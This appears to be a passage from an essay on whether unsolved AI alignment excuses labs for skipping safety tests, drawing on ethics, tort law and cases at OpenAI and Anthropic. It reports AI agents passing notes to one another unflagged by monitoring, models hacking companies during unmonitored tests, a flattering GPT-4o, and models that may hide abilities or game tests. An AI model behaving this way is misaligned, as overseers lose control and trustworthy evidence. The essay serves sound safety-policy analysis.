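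OpenAI's testing times seem to have drifted in a similar way, from six months for GPT-4 to days for o3. Nothing terrible had come to light after the hurried tests of GPT-4o, so the next short test was probably easier to accept. The company at first explained why its Pro models needed no full tests of their own, but later gave no specific explanation.

The burden of proof can also shift from those who want to go ahead to those who want to wait. Frances Kelsey put it on the company that wanted to sell thalidomide, but the night before the Challenger launch, engineers who wanted to wait for warmer weather were expected to prove that it was unsafe to fly. In March 2025, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, argued that one of the company's posts about its approach to safety subtly favoured releasing a model unless there was overwhelming evidence of immediate danger (Fortune,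 2025).

Habit is also a good explanation for what happened inside the labs in 2026. OpenAI deliberately left safeguards off in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models hacked three companies during Anthropic's own tests, which also lacked the monitoring the company uses on its public versions. No launch date was involved in running those tests unmonitored, and Anthropic is supposed to be the more careful of the two. When competitors make the same mistake, it may be how everyone in the field works. Vaughan's theory doesn't fit perfectly, because people have to see a warning before they can come to accept it. OpenAI's agents had been passing notes to one another for months, and its monitoring had failed to flag what they were doing.

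Trusting favourable numbers is a simpler mistake, and OpenAI made it with the flattering version of GPT-4o. People can make it without greed or despair, simply because a number looks more objective than a colleague's unease. The mistake also has a commercial side, since satisfied users tend to come back.

The lack of agreed standards, which OpenAI cited when it left out some biology tests, makes precautions easier to skip because a team can't easily tell when it has done too little. According to Gioino, Alan Chan of the research group GovAI told reporters that the tests companies publish may not represent how they use their models. But the lack of standards can't explain why companies broke promises they had written themselves.

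### Which explanation fits which case

The evidence for commercial pressure is strongest at Boeing, where investigators found the documents and the sums of money involved. Commercial pressure is also the most likely cause of the hurried GPT-4o launch and the short tests of o3, though the evidence for those comes from a handful of anonymous testers. At xAI, it probably combined with Musk's preference for a permissive chatbot and a very small safety team. Grünenthal and Merrell wanted to sell thalidomide quickly, when regulators demanded little evidence.

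Misplaced trust in user ratings mainly explains the April 2025 update. The missing safety reports are harder to explain by competitive pressure, since writing up finished tests takes so little work. Low priority and habit seem more likely explanations, particularly for the Pro models. OpenAI's unmonitored hacking tests also look more like a result of habit than of rushing.

The belief that precautions are futile clearly fits only Anthropic's change of policy, and only in the form that stopping is pointless if rivals continue. Even there, it is hard to separate from commercial pressure, because a company that fears being overtaken has both a noble and a selfish reason not to stop. Rules that applied to all companies would help distinguish the two explanations, because a company that still resisted stopping would have to give another reason.

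## Whether the difficulty of alignment excuses skipping precautions

The belief that precautions are futile explains few of the skipped tests and missing reports, but it could still be correct. A company that dropped a test to meet a launch date may have dropped one that was worthless anyway.

### The excuse as an argument

Nobody seems to have defended the excuse in full, though parts of it appear in company statements and in debates among researchers. A complete version would look roughly like this:

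1. Nobody can make a frontier model reliably aligned, or prove that it is.
2. A model may therefore be dangerous even if its developer has taken every ordinary precaution.
3. A company has no duty to take a precaution that can't make its model safe.
4. A company therefore does nothing wrong if it releases a model without the ordinary precautions.

Statements 1 and 2 are true, but statement 3 is weak. It would also excuse a carmaker for leaving out seat belts, because people wearing them still die in crashes. Defending statement 3 requires a further reason why precautions that don't ensure safety aren't worth taking. The best candidates are that nobody is obliged to do the impossible, that tests give false assurance, that they take time from better work, and that somebody else would release a similar model anyway.

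### Nobody is obliged to do the impossible

Most philosophers accept that "ought implies can", meaning that people have no duty to do what they can't. So if nobody knows how to build a reliably aligned model, a company does nothing wrong merely by failing to build one.

But companies already take all five ordinary precautions, at least sometimes. OpenAI could have tested the April 2025 update to GPT-4o for flattery, even though it couldn't have proved that the model would never mislead anyone.

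A company isn't to blame for alignment being difficult, but if it can't make its model safe, it can wait. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump over an opening drawbridge to save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing the whole family in the back seat. The family would refuse, even if the driver explained that nobody has found a safe way to jump a bridge.

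Häggström thinks the head of an AI company has an even stronger duty of restraint than the driver. The company doesn't know the odds, could harm billions of people and hasn't asked for their consent, whereas the driver at least asks his passengers. Häggström admits that consent is hard to apply, because giving every person a veto would end most technological progress. He wants the decision made democratically instead, after elections in which voters have heard a proper debate about the risk.

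He also puts the burden of proof on developers, as Frances Kelsey did with the makers of thalidomide. They should have to show before release that the risk is small. How small it must be is a matter of judgement. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of human extinction that a person would accept in return for the benefits of AI, and set his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each launch separately. If every new model carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 launches, and the leading companies together release that many in a few years.

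### Tests that a model might outwit

Häggström is also one of the harshest critics of testing. He gives three reasons why tests before release can't establish that a powerful model is safe:

- Testers can try only a tiny share of the situations that a model will meet, and users keep finding new abilities for months after a launch.
- A clever enough model might hide its abilities or intentions. Testers can then trust the results only if they already know that the model isn't deceiving them, which makes the reasoning circular.
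- Testers have to use the model before anyone knows whether it is safe. If it is dangerously good at manipulating people, it could start with them.

The circularity is the most serious of these problems, though testers can partly avoid it. OpenAI has proposed that testers check their methods on a model deliberately made hostile, so that they don't have to trust an unknown model's good behaviour. This works less well if models that become deceptive by accident hide their deception differently from the hostile model.

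Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses evidence of this kind. It argues that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, partly because of the company's experience with models it had trained to be hostile. The company also says it could be wrong if its models have stronger hidden abilities or notice tests more often than it believes, or if they change suddenly as they get larger.

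METR examined that argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

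Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as fairly lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. If those conditions affected the review at all, they probably made it milder. METR (2026) had already made the same criticism in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 and worried that a model's awareness of being tested weakens the results.

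These reviews support part of the excuse. Independent experts concluded that one of the most detailed safety arguments any AI company has written couldn't rule out misalignment. Their main reason for reassurance will also stop applying as models become more capable. It may already be weaker for the risk that models speed up AI research too much for people to control. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November after much deeper access to the company's data, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

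But METR could reach these conclusions only because Anthropic had tested its models, written down its reasoning and let outsiders read it. Measuring the models' capabilities gave the reviewers a usable answer even though nobody could be sure of the models' intentions. If Anthropic had skipped testing as futile, its models would have been just as risky, and nobody outside the company would have known about the weak monitoring.

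Failing a test can also be good evidence that a model is dangerous, even when passing it is poor evidence that the model is safe. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 new models are dangerous, and that dangerous models pass the test 70% of the time and harmless ones 95% of the time. The test then passes 140 dangerous models and 760 harmless ones, and fails 60 dangerous models and 40 harmless ones. A pass is nearly worthless because it lowers the chance that a model is dangerous only from 20% to about 16%, but a fail raises that chance to 60%. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra on evidence of this kind.

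This asymmetry disappears if dangerous models always pass the tests. Some future model may be good enough at deception to do this, and Häggström thinks companies should assume that such a model already exists, since nobody will know in advance when it will arrive. He concludes that building ever more powerful models without meaningful guarantees is morally impermissible, not that companies may release models untested.

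Most people in the industry would reject a requirement to prove a model safe before release as too strict, and they have a case, since delay has drawbacks too. But a company that is willing to release a model without proof of safety has accepted that weaker evidence is enough to act on, and tests provide such evidence. It is therefore inconsistent for the company to skip tests on the grounds that they can't prove the model is safe.

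Before the first nuclear explosion in 1945, some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that it might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them investigated and found this very unlikely, but their report ended by calling further work "highly desirable". Häggström compares this to OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which concluded that the model probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources, and added that more research was needed. Both projects went ahead, and he thinks both were reckless. Still, the people in charge didn't treat the uncertainty of the answer as a reason not to check.

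### False assurance

A weak test can do harm if people trust it too readily. For instance, OpenAI might have listened to the experts who were uneasy about the flattering GPT-4o if it had not run an A/B test of the model.

The danger is greatest where nobody agrees on what a good result looks like. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report good scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has just taught the models to game them. Cotra worries that enthusiasm for having outsiders "verify" companies' safety claims is premature, because those claims aren't yet clear enough to verify.

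Cotra wants companies to publish more of their evidence, so that other researchers can argue about it and work towards proper standards. That seems a better response to an immature science than ceasing to collect evidence. A company can also reduce false assurance with very little effort by stating in its system card what a test can't show, and by keeping its other safeguards in place after a good result.

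### Time taken from better work

A safety researcher who spends a month testing a product can't spend that month trying to solve alignment. If nothing short of a solution would prevent a catastrophe, routine testing might look like a distraction. In a team of fixed size, testing does take time away from alignment research, and some tests probably aren't worth that time.

But the argument works only if the time saved goes to better work. When OpenAI squeezed its tests of GPT-4o into a week, it launched earlier, and nobody has suggested that the testers spent the following weeks on alignment research. Longer tests also take little labour. In a company of 3,000 people, ten testers working two extra weeks use about 0.01% of a year's labour, which the company can take from marketing or product development as easily as from alignment research.

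Several of the precautions take little time away from research. Giving someone the power to block a launch requires no laboratory time, and publishing the results of finished tests requires a few days of writing. Testing also helps researchers, because they can't study a failure until someone has found it, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2.

Outsiders can also do some of the work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that in October the company began giving a METR team much the same access as its own employees. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess, and METR will publish its findings. The arrangement doesn't completely remove the trade-off, because Anthropic's staff still have to answer the evaluators' questions and few people have the right skills. But it shows that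 a frontier company can allow this kind of review without first solving alignment.

### "Someone else will release it anyway"

Philosophers have studied the excuse that someone else would do it anyway for decades, often with weapons research in mind. Jonathan Glover examined it in his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". A scientist who takes a job developing biological weapons may say, perhaps truthfully, that an equally good scientist would otherwise take it. Glover took the argument seriously because he thought whether an act is wrong depends a great deal on its consequences.

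He was much less patient with people who say that their own contribution is too small to count. He imagined 100 hungry bandits who descend on a village where 100 people are each about to eat a plate of 100 beans. Each bandit steals one plate, so each has clearly harmed somebody. The next week the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every plate. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, but by the end the plates are just as empty. Glover concluded that a tiny share of a harm still counts. An AI company that adds slightly to the world's risk is in the same position as one of these bandits, even if nobody could trace a disaster to its launch.

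In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if that one act makes no difference. In his example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him, so each can say that he would have died anyway. Similarly, if five companies release models that help criminals make weapons, each can say that the criminals could have used one of the other four models. If that excused one company, it would excuse all five, and nobody would be responsible for the harm they did together.

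In Parfit's example the other gunman really does fire, but in most AI launches the company is only predicting that a rival will release a similar model, and it may be wrong. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a rival will release an equally dangerous model within six months. If the company holds back, there is a 20% chance that it prevents the harm altogether and an 80% chance that it delays the harm by up to six months, which gives people time to fix the flaws that the model could exploit. Acting on the prediction can also make it come true, if the rival would have waited but launches because the company did.

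Häggström gives four likely reasons why the leaders of AI companies press on despite the dangers they talk about: they think somebody else will do it, they believe their own company should get there first, they are confident they can handle the problem, and they have ordinary commercial incentives. He thinks all four are at work, but writes that "an explanation for a behavior is not automatically an excuse for it." He compares a company that reasons this way to a player who always betrays the other in a prisoner's dilemma, where both would do better by cooperating.

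Like Anthropic's case against pausing alone, a claim about rivals does little to justify skipping a test.

### When an unreliable precaution is worth its cost

Judge Learned Hand gave American law its best-known formula for carelessness in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose and sank in New York Harbor while its attendant was away. An owner is careless, Hand wrote, if the burden of a precaution (*B*) is less than the probability of the accident (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*). His formula treats the precaution as if it would work. For AI, where it may well not, a company should also multiply by *q*, the chance that the precaution prevents the harm. The precaution is then worth taking if

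*B* < *q* × *P* × *L*.

Suppose, using hypothetical numbers, that two more weeks of testing for catastrophic misuse would cost a company $50 million, mostly in delayed revenue. Without the tests, the model has a 0.5% chance of causing $200 billion in damage, the scale of harm that OpenAI's framework calls severe. The expected loss is therefore $1 billion. The tests break even if they have a 5% chance of preventing the disaster, since 5% of $1 billion is $50 million. At 10%, they are worth twice their cost, even though they would fail to prevent it nine times out of ten.

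The smallest worthwhile *q* depends heavily on the price of the precaution:

| Precaution | *B* | *P* | *L* | Smallest *q* at which it pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A test for flattery | $200,000 | 10% | $100 million | 2% |
| Two more weeks of testing for catastrophic misuse | $50 million | 0.5% | $200 billion | 5% |
| A one-year pause by a single company | $30 billion | 0.5% | $200 billion | None, since even a perfect pause would prevent only $1 billion of expected loss |

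Nobody has measured *q* for any real safety test. But a company can work out how low *q* would have to be for the test not to be worth running, and ask whether anyone seriously believes it is that low. A cheap test that probably won't work is still worth running unless it is almost certain not to work.

Pessimism about alignment affects both *q* and *P*. Someone who thinks models are getting better at fooling tests should lower *q*, but presumably also thinks the models are more dangerous, and so should raise *P*. If *q* falls from 10% to 5% while *P* rises from 0.5% to 2%, the value of the two weeks of testing doubles from $100 million to $200 million. A higher *P* also strengthens the case for a long pause. If *P* were 20%, the expected loss would be $40 billion, and a pause would be worth its cost if it had a 75% chance of preventing the disaster.

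Tests can make a disaster more likely if they give false assurance. Suppose the tests have a 10% chance of preventing the disaster, but the company responds to a good result by dropping some monitoring that would have had a 15% chance of preventing it. If the two don't overlap, the company has spent $50 million on tests and raised its expected loss by another $50 million (5% of $1 billion). This is the best quantitative case for skipping a test, but it depends entirely on the company dropping the monitoring. If the company keeps the monitoring, it gets the full 10% benefit from the tests.

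Hand's formula becomes unreliable when the possible loss is everyone on Earth. Häggström points out that a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people means 8,000 deaths on average, which is a lot for one product. But he doesn't treat this calculation as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can justify almost anything. A company may also be tempted to count only the losses it would have to pay for, but Hand meant to include harm to other people.

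### How the law treats the excuse

No court appears to have ruled on whether unsolved alignment excuses a missing precaution, but courts have heard similar arguments about other products. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges up the US east coast when a storm sank two of the barges. The tugs had no working radios, so their captains missed the weather forecasts. At the time, only one company on the coast supplied its tugs with radios. Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs' owner responsible in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). He wrote that a whole industry might be too slow to adopt a useful device, and that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission."

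An AI company therefore can't count on escaping blame in an American court by showing that its competitors also skipped a test. That weakens OpenAI's argument that nobody had set a standard for the biology tests it left out. But Hand's reasoning relied on a suitable radio being cheap and reasonably reliable. A court could say the same of a basic sycophancy test, but probably not of an experimental method for detecting deception.

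American law also has a rule that resembles the excuse more closely. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), a summary of the law that many courts follow, makes an exception for "unavoidably unsafe" products. Its main example is the early rabies vaccine, which could injure patients badly but protected them from a disease that was almost always fatal. The seller of such a product doesn't have to pay for every injury it causes if the benefits justify the risk and the seller has prepared the product properly and given adequate warnings.

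An AI company could argue that a frontier model is also useful and impossible to make fully safe. But a company that had skipped the ordinary precautions would struggle to show that it met the rule's conditions of proper preparation and adequate warning, because it had not tested the model or looked for its dangers. Injured customers can usually still sue for negligence. Courts have applied the rule mostly to medicines and vaccines, and they are still working out when a chatbot counts as a product.

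The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, is a newer version of the same idea. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Injured people have to prove only that the product was defective and harmed them, not that the manufacturer was careless. A manufacturer can defend itself by proving that scientific and technical knowledge wasn't advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, although member states can restrict this defence in some circumstances.

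The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, regardless of what the company knew or what its rivals usually did. Researchers had published tests for sycophancy well before April 2025, so OpenAI could hardly have called that defect undiscoverable. The manufacturer also has to take account of knowledge that emerges while it still controls the product, so a company that runs its model on its own servers can't rely only on what scientists knew on launch day.

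A new kind of failure might still qualify for the defence, but an English case on an older version of it suggests that the defence could be narrow. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions, many of them before any test could find the virus in donated blood. The judge rejected the defence because doctors already knew that some blood was infected, even if they couldn't tell which bags. AI companies have warned for years that their models may deceive people. Courts in the European Union don't have to follow the judge's reasoning, but if they do, a company whose model deceived someone would find it hard to argue that nobody could have discovered the problem.

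### Pessimists who still want precautions

If the difficulty of alignment were a good reason to stop trying, the people most convinced of it should be the first to stop, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known pessimist about alignment, has argued for continuing. On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, announced in a post that MIRI's new strategy was to help humanity "die with dignity". The post's title was partly an April Fools' joke, but the argument was serious. He thought humanity would almost certainly fail to solve alignment in time, and that people should still do whatever improved the odds.

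Yudkowsky measured dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival. On this scale, raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% counts for about as much as raising it from 50% to 67%, because each roughly doubles the odds. A person can therefore achieve a lot by this measure even when the situation is nearly hopeless. *MIRI's “Death with Dignity” in 60 seconds* explains that the idea was meant to give a reachable goal to people who think nothing they do has a decent chance of working. Such people often do nothing, when they should do whatever has the best chance, however small.

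Some readers found this depressing. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* proposes an alternative from card games. A losing player's "outs" are the few cards that could still win the game, and the player should assume one of them is coming and play accordingly. The two sides disagreed about motivation, but both wanted to raise the odds.

MIRI's later strategy is even further from excusing skipped precautions. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) gives the institute's objective as persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. People at MIRI don't expect a company's tests to contain a superhuman AI, so they partly accept the excuse's premise about the limits of testing, but they conclude that nobody should build the model.

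Holden Karnofsky is more hopeful, and replied to Yudkowsky in 2023 with the idea of "success without dignity". He expected society to handle AI badly, with fallible alignment methods, rules that companies can game, and careless people even at the best labs. He still saw a chance of more than 10% that humanity would avoid an AI takeover, even if the groups working on the problem grew no further and there were no surprising breakthroughs. He compared such weak protection to a bed net with large holes, which may still protect the person sleeping under it from malaria.

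Several of the measures Karnofsky thought might help were fairly ordinary, such as aggressive testing for bad behaviour and using some AI systems to look for dangers in others. He argued that companies might invest in them partly to avoid lawsuits. If the outcome depends that much on luck, small improvements are worth having, because nobody can know beforehand which one will matter. Karnofsky later led the rewrite in which Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. This is reasonably consistent with his earlier position, because he gave up an extremely expensive precaution that he thought would fail if one company took it alone, and kept the cheaper ones.

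*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an October statement in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company's safeguards have blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons. Outsiders can't easily check this, and Amodei was defending his company's record at the time. But if he is right, imperfect filters on an imperfectly aligned model have already stopped some people who might have been trying to do serious harm.

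### Where the excuse keeps some force

The excuse is strongest for precautions that require large sacrifices and are unlikely to work. A company can reasonably argue against stopping for years on its own, but that argument is much weaker if everyone else agrees to stop too. Similarly, a law that required proof of alignment before any release would amount to a ban on frontier models. A government might have good reasons for a ban, but it should propose one openly instead of calling it a testing requirement.

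The difficulty of alignment also affects how much blame a company deserves when its model fails. Suppose a company runs the best available tests, releases its model gradually, monitors it closely and publishes what it finds, and the model then fails in a way nobody had imagined. The company may still have to pay for the damage, particularly in Europe, but it would be unfair to call it reckless. A company that skipped those steps can't make the same defence, because nobody can tell whether the steps would have caught the problem.

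In the hardest case, which Häggström and METR both worry about, models become capable enough to cause a catastrophe and good enough at deception to pass every test of their intentions. For that danger, *q* would be close to zero, and a company could fairly decide that another month of the same tests would be a waste of time. But it would then have no good evidence that the model was safe, and it could still choose not to release it.
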